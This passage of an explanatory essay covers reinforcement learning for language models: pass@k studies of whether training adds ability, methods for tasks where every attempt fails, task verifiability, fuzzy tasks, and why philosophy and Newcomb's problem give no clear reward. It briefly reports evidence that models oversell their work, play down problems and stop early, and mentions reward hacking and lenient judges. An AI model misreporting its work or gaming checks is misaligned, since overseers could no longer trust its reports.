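The recording scored 71,500 points, and the trained agent scored 74,500. The researchers who made the recording were novice players and used a tool to rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent was rewarded for points rather than for copying, so it could improve on the recording. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappeared after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. Go-Explore later scored far more without a human recording, although it used some information about the game.

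The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated some actions at random, and the method did much worse on two other Atari games. The method also needs a simulator that can restore saved states.

Demonstrations can also supplement relabelling. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports tests on the same three robot tasks, without the head start for lifting. Relabelling alone failed every time on one task, and a method that added demonstrations clearly outperformed it.

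### Pretraining as a head start

Language models start closer to success because of pretraining. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so a pass-or-fail check would practically never give a reward. After pretraining on human text, the model writes mostly sensible answers, and some of them are correct.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started close enough to success to get useful feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every question had a 15.6% success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer and almost none would be entirely correct, so nearly every group would give the model something to learn. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower.

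The choice of pretrained model can greatly affect the results of reinforcement learning. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) applied the same reinforcement-learning procedure to three 8-billion-parameter models, using very hard mathematics problems. Two of the models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and their best results were 3.5% and 3.9%. The third was pretrained on about 36 trillion and reached 84%. The models also differ in design and in the mix of their training text, so Kazakov and Javat treat the link to the amount of pretraining as a hypothesis. Under some settings the third model fell below 5%, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacked the necessary knowledge.

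### New ability or better selection?

If a model learns only from its own successes, training might just make it repeat what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

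1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 821 mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

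| Reinforcement-learning updates | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems when given many attempts, while the base model solved those 19 and four others.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with many attempts might guess correctly. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They excluded problems that were easy to guess and one ambiguous case. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems left. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

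Later studies mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In Verma's test on 30 problems, the base model solved 20 within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so Verma cancelled a planned longer run.

Other researchers had reported that ProRL, a longer training recipe, let models solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models, including ProRL's second version, with the models they started from. All but a small part of the gains came from finishing answers within the length limit or from more reliably solving problems the starting model already solved sometimes. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points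 on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL's second version, the physics gain at its own length limit came from finishing answers within that limit.

### A few changed words

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of this training as "sparse policy selection". They gave base models and their trained versions the same partial answers and compared each model's most likely next token. The tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Even there, the trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely.

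The researchers then let the base model write answers, but replaced its token wherever the trained model's most probable token was different. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, as it had to, because both models always picked their most probable token and the replacements therefore reproduced the trained model's answers. The more informative findings are that so few replacements were needed and that random ones didn't help.

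Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a stronger test in which the base model took some tokens from the trained model and chose the others partly at random. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. Using the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

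Akgül and colleagues also trained models without reinforcement learning, by adjusting their choices only where the base model was uncertain. These models matched or beat the reinforcement-learning versions on mathematics at about a thousandth of the cost. The method still needed an answer key and problems that the base model sometimes solved.

These results show few changes, but even a few can amount to a new ability. In the corridor, a beginner gives the correct door a 50% chance at every step, so the right choice is always among its top two, yet it gets through only once in about a million attempts. The answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% of positions is roughly 250 choices, and an early one can change the rest of the answer.

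Whether a model "could already" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, and they base their argument on results with up to about a thousand attempts.

### An experiment in which training did add something

Even within such budgets, reinforcement learning can sometimes go beyond the base model. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on an artificial language whose rules replace one string of letters with another. They generated all the pretraining text themselves, so they knew that it contained only single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a".

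The model then had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward only if the final letter was right. On the harder problems, going one step at a time took too many tokens. The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. After training, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

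These shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 updates, so a short run would have missed them. Most of the training problems were short enough to solve one step at a time, which gave the model early successes to build on. A version that only imitated its own successful answers improved faster at first but levelled off, partly because it also copied the invalid steps in those answers.

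The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. The two results show that training with pass-or-fail rewards can produce solutions the base model can't readily find. They don't show that standard mathematics training does the same, because both tasks reward shortcuts built from familiar steps.

### Help when every attempt fails

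If a model fails every attempt at a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, so several methods bring in outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues first measured which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

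Another option is to reveal the answer temporarily. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to match descriptions of security threats with standard codes, such as one of 944 codes for software weaknesses. If none of a model's eight attempts was fully correct, the program usually showed the correct code to a slowly updated copy of the model and prompted it for a short explanation. The program discarded explanations that led to the wrong code, gave away the hint or were of poor quality. The model then learned to produce the remaining explanations from the question alone.

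Across four models and 12 tests, average scores rose by 15.8 percentage points, 4.3 more than with GRPO alone. But an explanation that starts from a known answer may still be a rationalisation. The verifier can check the code but not whether the reasoning would have led to it.

For long tasks, a model may need help at only one point. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, trained models to repair software and to answer research questions by searching documents. When every attempt at a task failed, their method, SPLICE, took the following steps:

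1. A much larger model chose a point in one failed attempt and wrote three alternative continuations, each at most about 30% as long as an average attempt.
2. The smaller model took over after each continuation and tried three times to finish the task.
3. The program discarded continuations that never led to success and trained the smaller model on the rest, giving more weight to those that succeeded more often.

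Testing the continuations in this way matters because a step that helps the larger model may be useless to a smaller one that can't follow it up. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
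| Imitation of full solutions, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| SPLICE | 25.7 | 29.3 | 61.2 | 50.7 |

SPLICE's solve rate was only 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points higher than that of imitation followed by GRPO. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from having a stronger model's help in any form. On software tasks that the model had initially failed, it learned to solve 18.9% with SPLICE, compared with 8.1% with GRPO, leaving more than four-fifths unsolved.

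Help during training doesn't always carry over to new problems. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the physical setup of each problem in five different ways. This changed the model's behaviour in training, but Yang found no clear improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

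All these methods need a test for success, a solved example, or both. For an essay about free will, a backward curriculum could start from the last page of a published paper, but the program would still have to score the new ending. Revealing the answer would require one that people agree on, and splicing would require a way to tell which inserted passage had made the essay succeed.

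## What makes a task checkable

Relabelling, backward curricula and borrowed solutions help a learner reach a reward that a program can already compute. Many tasks have no such program, and it isn't obvious whether anyone could write one. Much depends on how hard it is to judge an answer compared with producing it.

### Sudoku and long sums

There are 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways to fill the 51 empty squares of a typical sudoku puzzle. To check a finished grid, a program only has to confirm that it keeps the starting digits and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this difference in difficulty between solving and checking the asymmetry of verification.

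Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others are harder to check. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

The gap also depends on what the checker has available. A competition problem in mathematics is trivial to check with an answer key, and a program is easy to check with a good set of test cases. Someone has to prepare these in advance, but they can then be reused for any number of attempts. Wei also gives an example where preparation helps only partly, in which a list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player" but doesn't help with obscure players.

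Language models show a similar pattern when they check answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking helped most, relative to how well models solved the tasks, on two sets of mathematics problems, sudoku and another type of logic puzzle. Checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A model that hasn't learned the capital of a country can't recognise the right city.

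### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

Wei argues that being able to check solutions amounts to being able to build a training environment for reinforcement learning. He proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
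- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the true quality as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The environment has to be resettable, so the learner can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. The first two conditions concern the attempts rather than the check, which is the subject of all five of Wei's. Trading on a live stock market, for example, is rewardable because a program can score its profit exactly, but it isn't resettable because the program can't rerun the same day with a different trade.

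Low noise is hard to achieve, even for practical tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested automatic judges of agents that operate websites and other software. One earlier judge accepted at least 22% of failed attempts and another at least 45%. If an agent succeeded 5% of the time, and the better of these two judges accepted every success and 22% of the failures, about four-fifths of the rewarded attempts would be failures. Random mistakes would average out over many attempts, but if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of failure, training will make that failure more common. A more carefully designed judge reduced wrong acceptances to nearly zero and agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other.

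Tests that look objective can be noisy too. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes checks for agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the system's checks mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official checks more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong solutions is the greater danger in training because it rewards failures.

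Whether a task's reward is continuous can determine whether the task looks trainable at all. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking successive models to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded pass or fail, but the number of requirements each attempt met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. Someone who saw only the pass-or-fail grades in 2023 would have concluded that reinforcement learning had no signal to learn from. Even the requirement count might have distinguished few of the weakest models' attempts from one another.

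### Does training get easier as checking does?

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade, and that nearly all of them meet his first four conditions. He also points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can check whether the inner hexagons fit and measure the outer one, so the problem meets all five conditions.

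However, researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade, as *benchmarking real work* points out, so they include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some informal evidence from outside benchmarks that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early, mostly on tasks that a program can't easily check. But those tasks also tend to be larger and more difficult, so poor checking may not be the only cause.

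Alperen Keles objects that easy checking isn't enough, and gives the example of prime factorization. A program can check an answer by multiplying the factors, but the product doesn't show how close a wrong answer was. The correct factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. The guess 13 × 619 gives 8,047, which is only 4 off, but neither factor is right. The guess 83 × 101 is off by 332, even though 83 is correct. No published method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on ordinary computers, and a learner that guesses and checks would do no better than the agent in the corridor with 20 pairs of doors. Keles concludes that a learner needs "verifiable progress", which comes close to Wei's fifth condition.

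A model could learn to carry out a known factoring algorithm, but it would have that algorithm's limits. Wei could also answer that his prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". That qualification makes the prediction hard to refute, because if training fails on a checkable problem, anyone can say the problem was impossible. The claim that the two quantities are "proportional" is also hard to test without a scale for either one.

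Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, come closest to providing a scale. They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from American occupations for how feasible reinforcement learning would be. Physical tasks scored zero, and the rest were rated from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easy the setting is to simulate and how a grader could verify the work. Verification was one of the two lowest-scoring features. Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76 out of 100, while musicians and chief executives scored lower than in indices of general exposure to AI. Two other models produced very similar rankings. The index can't show that Wei is right, however, because its scoring counts easy verification as an advantage.

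The evidence supports a weaker claim than Wei's. A good check makes training possible and easy to repeat, but how fast a model learns also depends on how often it succeeds and on what it can learn from a failure.

### Programs that halt

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that checking a solution is normally easier than finding one. In computer science, P is roughly the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief is not evidence about other problems.

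The post gives a counterexample. Writing a program that halts (finishes running) is easy, since it can just print one word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

One reply is that asking for a program that halts is like asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile barely over six inches is difficult to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, the customer can reject any program that is too hard to follow. Another reply is that the customer can demand a proof that the program halts.

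An answer can be easier to check when its maker also supplies the information used to produce it. For example, anyone can make a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime, but if the maker also provides the two primes, the check takes one multiplication.

Sending back doubtful work is less reliable when someone is trying to deceive the checker. Defenders of the objection note that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure, because a hostile author can hide a single flaw anywhere in it. Reward hacking can create the same difficulty without hostile intent.

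Others argue that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second AI system could search for flaws and show them to a person. This helps, but confirming the flaws it finds doesn't show that there are no others.

In reinforcement learning, a checker doesn't have to handle every possible answer. It can reject good answers it can't verify, as long as the learner can still find some that it accepts. A model can therefore be trained to write simple programs that halt, even though the halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program. Tasks are harder when even the best answers contain nothing a checker could use to confirm them.

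### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike introduced a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in 2024 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Leike works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, develops the distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Most research lies somewhere between the two.

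Tasks that are hard to define can still be easy to supervise. No one can write a complete rule for deciding whether a picture shows a bus, since buses vary in shape and colour and a tree may hide half of one. Yet people recognise buses at a glance and nearly always agree, so developers can collect their labels and train a network on them.

Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Most 19th-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. An AI system rewarded for pleasing those physicists would have learned to write good papers about the aether.

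Systematic errors matter more than random ones because adding reviewers doesn't remove them. If each of 11 reviewers is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If they all share a mistaken assumption, asking 11 of them is no better than asking one. Physicists, for example, abandoned their shared belief in the aether only after new evidence from an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

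There has been little progress on training models for hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that his team worked on this for much of 2025 without much success and doesn't know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning. If so, the tasks researchers can use to test a training method may not be the ones that need it.

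### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people gather information from the setting where they use it. The environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment, because tomorrow's weather soon shows whether today's forecast was right, and the next forecast will be a similar task.

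In an example of a wicked environment from Hogarth's earlier work, an early 20th-century physician seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. The feedback was prompt and clear, but it strengthened his false belief that he could predict the disease.

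Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors in intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of experts such as firefighters, published a joint paper in 2009 on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that it can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

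KataGo's defeats also fit the idea of a wicked environment, because its training games rarely contained the rings of stones that opponents later used to beat it.

### Answers that arrive too late

A ten-year forecast has a correct answer, but no one can check it yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this is common in writing about the future, which people have to judge before the facts are in. A training program that used the actual outcome as its feedback would have to wait ten years for it.

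Developers can partly avoid waiting for forecasts to resolve by testing a model on events that happened after its training data ends. Carlsmith suggests this for shorter forecasts, and also mentions training new models only on older text, which costs much more. To practise ten-year forecasts, a model would have to learn from text at least ten years old, and developers would have to exclude any later text that reveals the answers.

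Even a known outcome is weak evidence of how good a single forecast was. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the worse forecaster gets the better score, 0.04 against 0.09. Over many such events, the better forecaster averages 0.21 and the other 0.22. That gap would take about 340 independent events to reach twice its standard error, a usual threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

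### Answers too dangerous to wait for

In some cases the most direct check would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of drug testing. Giving a new drug to patients is the most informative test, but it could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on people.

Griffin argues that research to make AI more capable gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback, such as benchmark scores or a company's profits, but alignment research may have no such feedback. No one can release a superintelligent system with harmful aims, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. Asking people whether the research looks good is safe, but it rewards work that is merely convincing.

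*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research doesn't differ so drastically from other research. Leike's experience offers some support. His team measures alignment with automated audits, in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect but useful, and reports that Anthropic's models improved on it considerably during 2025. But he expects such methods to work less well once people can no longer understand what the models are doing. The disagreement is largely about whether tests on systems that people can safely observe will predict how more capable systems behave.

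### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith orders research by how people evaluate it. He puts what he calls "number go up" research at the easy end, where a single measurement shows whether the work succeeded. For example, an engineer who changes a language model's design can measure whether the model predicts text better.

The next category is normal science, such as biology or physics. Reviewers judge whether an experiment was well designed and what the results mean, and they can't settle either question with a single number. But experiments can contradict a bad interpretation, and mathematicians can check a calculation. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are strong. He thinks people have a fairly good record of judging this kind of work.

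Conceptual research is work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, because experiments and formal methods don't help much. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, writing about the future and some political debates. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

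Carlsmith considers people's record of judging conceptual research much weaker, because disagreements last so long. He doesn't conclude that AI will necessarily be worse at it, and he notes that conceptual research has one practical advantage, since no one has to wait for a laboratory experiment.

### Six tasks compared

The following table applies Wei's conditions to six tasks. It assumes that people judge the last three, because a program could score them only with a proxy reward, which is a computable substitute for the quality people want.

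| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished game of Go | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Competition mathematics, with an answer key | yes | yes | yes | mostly | no |
| A ten-year forecast | yes | no | yes, after ten years | no | yes, after ten years |
| A short story | no | no | partly | no | no |
| A choice of research direction | partly | no | no | no | no |
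| A philosophical argument | no | no | no | no | no |

Go meets every criterion except continuous reward, because a game is either won or lost. Mathematics also lacks continuous reward, and a model can occasionally reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a finer score, so the lack of continuous reward does little harm when the learner succeeds some of the time.

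The forecast fails on speed and noise, although it has an objective answer and a precise scoring rule.

A short story is hard to check because readers want different things, so there is no objective truth about whether it is good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where such disagreement is irreducible, no check that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. If 70% of readers like a story and 30% don't, either verdict is wrong for at least 30% of them. Reading also takes minutes instead of seconds, and hiring more readers adds to the cost.

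Later discoveries can show that a research direction was a good choice, so the choice partly meets the condition of objective truth. But the results take years, luck affects them, and each test requires a whole research project. Usually no one finds out what the rejected direction would have produced, just as the server repair log contained no record of what the other remedy would have done.

A philosophical argument meets none of the five conditions, and readers' approval is weaker evidence of quality for an argument than for a story. When readers enjoy a story, its author has achieved much of their aim, but an argument can persuade every reader and still be wrong.

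## Why philosophy gives no clear training signal

The argument that philosophy lacks a usable reward has five premises:

1. Training needs a procedure that tells better answers from worse.
2. Philosophy has no agreed answer key.
3. Observation rarely settles philosophical questions.
4. Expert approval is an uncertain guide to quality and can reward persuasiveness.
5. Philosophers disagree about the standards of good philosophy.

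Training programs usually get their scores from an answer key, a test of the outcome, a judge or a list of criteria. Premises 2 to 5 give reasons to doubt each of these sources in philosophy.

### The comparison with drawing hands

A model can learn some philosophy from pretraining, without any scores, but it learns from careless arguments as readily as from careful ones. To train it only on good philosophy, developers would have to pick out the good texts, which again requires a way to tell better from worse.

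Wei Dai, a self-taught writer on AI and philosophy, compares the problem with drawing hands. When he wrote *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), image generators produced convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers. Good training pictures were scarce, since hands take up little of most photographs and objects often hide parts of them. Dai thought developers would solve this problem in the end, but saw no similar way out for philosophy:

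| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Are good examples scarce in the training data? | yes | yes |
| Can people easily produce more of them? | yes, with a camera | no |
| Do people understand the principles involved? | yes, from anatomy | no |
| Can people easily recognise a bad result? | yes | no |

Dai later reported that image generators had become much better at hands. That fits the comparison, though it is no evidence about philosophy.

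One reader pointed out that a shortage of training data can mean either that good examples are hard to collect, as with pictures of hands, or that people can't say which examples are good. Dai thinks either could be true of philosophy. Developers could pay philosophers to gather good examples if the only problem is collecting them, but this won't help if philosophers can't identify them.

### An answer key that many philosophers would reject

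The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, shows how far philosophers are from agreeing on the answers. Of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, 1,785 took part. The table counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer. Some chose more than one answer, and some chose none of those listed.

| Topic | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
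| Free will | compatible with determinism, 59% | exists but is incompatible with it, 19%; doesn't exist, 11% |
| The mind | physical, 52% | not physical, 32% |
| Objective moral facts | exist, 62% | don't exist, 26% |
| Ethics | based on virtues, 37% | based on duties, 32%; based on consequences, 31% |
| The external world | real and knowable, 80% | dependent on minds, 7%; unknowable, 5% |

If a training program treated the majority view on free will as correct, it would mark about two-fifths of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey wrong. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat their results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth.

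Even with a correct answer key, the reward would depend only on an essay's conclusion and not on the quality of its reasoning. An essay with a new argument for the correct view of free will would earn no more than one that repeats a textbook. A key can also penalise good reasoning that leads to a different conclusion. In the same survey, 70% of philosophers thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

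Waiting for philosophers to agree doesn't look promising either. Among people who answered both this survey and an earlier 2009 survey, relative support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points.

### Have philosophers made progress?

Philosophers have reached less agreement than mathematicians over a similar period, though both begin by disagreeing about open problems. Chalmers compares the two fields in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). David Hilbert published a list of 23 open mathematical problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912.

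Chalmers claims that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than scientists have. He doesn't conclude that philosophy makes no progress, and he thinks philosophers have converged on smaller points, especially negative ones, such as that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

Daniel Stoljar, whom *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) lists among the optimists, argues in his 2017 book *Philosophical Progress* that philosophers have solved many earlier problems and moved on to new ones that go by the same names. He rejects the more pessimistic inference, set out in an article on Oxford University Press's blog, that philosophers make no progress because they can't agree on their answers. The debate over whether the mind is physical may be an example. In 1637, Descartes argued that no machine could use words flexibly enough to answer whatever people said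 to it, and this was one of his reasons for thinking the mind isn't physical. Chatbots now do this, so that reason has failed, but philosophers still argue about whether the mind is physical.

If Stoljar is right that philosophers have already solved some problems, developers could build an answer key from those solutions. It would help a model avoid old mistakes, but developers couldn't use it to score answers to open questions.

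### Questions that observation leaves open

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that philosophy, and especially ethics, has no equivalent of the past events with known outcomes that forecasters can practise on. Researchers can measure how a medical experiment affects pigs, but the measurements don't show whether it is right to use pigs this way. The history of ethics shows which views people came to share, but not whether those views were correct.

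Observation has settled some questions that people once called philosophical. Physics separated from philosophy, and psychology and linguistics did so later. But Chalmers argues that the later sciences answered only a small share of the questions that philosophers considered most important in 1809 or 1909. Questions may also leave philosophy once researchers find a way to test them, which would leave mostly questions that no one can test.

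A better objection is that mathematicians rarely use experiments and still reach agreement. They have proofs, which other mathematicians and computer programs can check. A lack of observations therefore prevents training only in fields that have no other way to check answers.

### Newcomb's problem

Sometimes a dispute continues even when observation gives a clear result. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person is presented with a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind.

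| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxers conclude that taking one box is rational. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in place and the choice can't move it. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between two principles. One is to maximise expected utility, and the other, dominance, is to take an option that is better in every possible case. In the 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers favoured two boxes and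 31% favoured one.

Two-boxers such as Lewis accept that one-boxers end up richer on average. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he argues that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer similarly complains that it is unfair to compare the long-run winnings of people who had different opportunities.

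Lewis also looked for an argument that one-boxers would have to accept. He imagined a predictor that rewards whatever choice one-boxers consider irrational. If such a predictor were possible, one-boxers would have to admit that irrational people can predictably become rich. But one-boxers judge a choice by the winnings they would expect after making it, so an announced reward of a million makes that choice rational by their standard. The predictor is therefore impossible, because the choice it rewards would have to be both rational and irrational. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff.

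A developer could easily train an agent on its winnings in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box earns more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the agent would learn to do that. In an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ordinary learning algorithms settled on the choice with the highest expected utility.

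A two-boxer could write a different reward that is just as easy to compute, such as the winnings minus the most the agent could have taken from the boxes as they stood. Taking one box would then always score −$1,000, and taking both would always score $0. Each reward reliably trains one answer, but the developer must decide what makes a choice rational before choosing between them.

### When a payoff reward trains two-boxing

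Even a reward based on winnings doesn't always lead to one-boxing. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. They used smaller rewards, with 10 in the opaque box if the predictor filled it and 5 in the transparent one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and the expected rewards are:

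one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at any fixed value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 earns an average of 5 from one box and 10 from both, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the agent ends up always taking both and earning only 5. This happens because the agent compares the two actions under its current policy and doesn't account for the fact that the predictor would fill the opaque box more often if the agent took one box more often.

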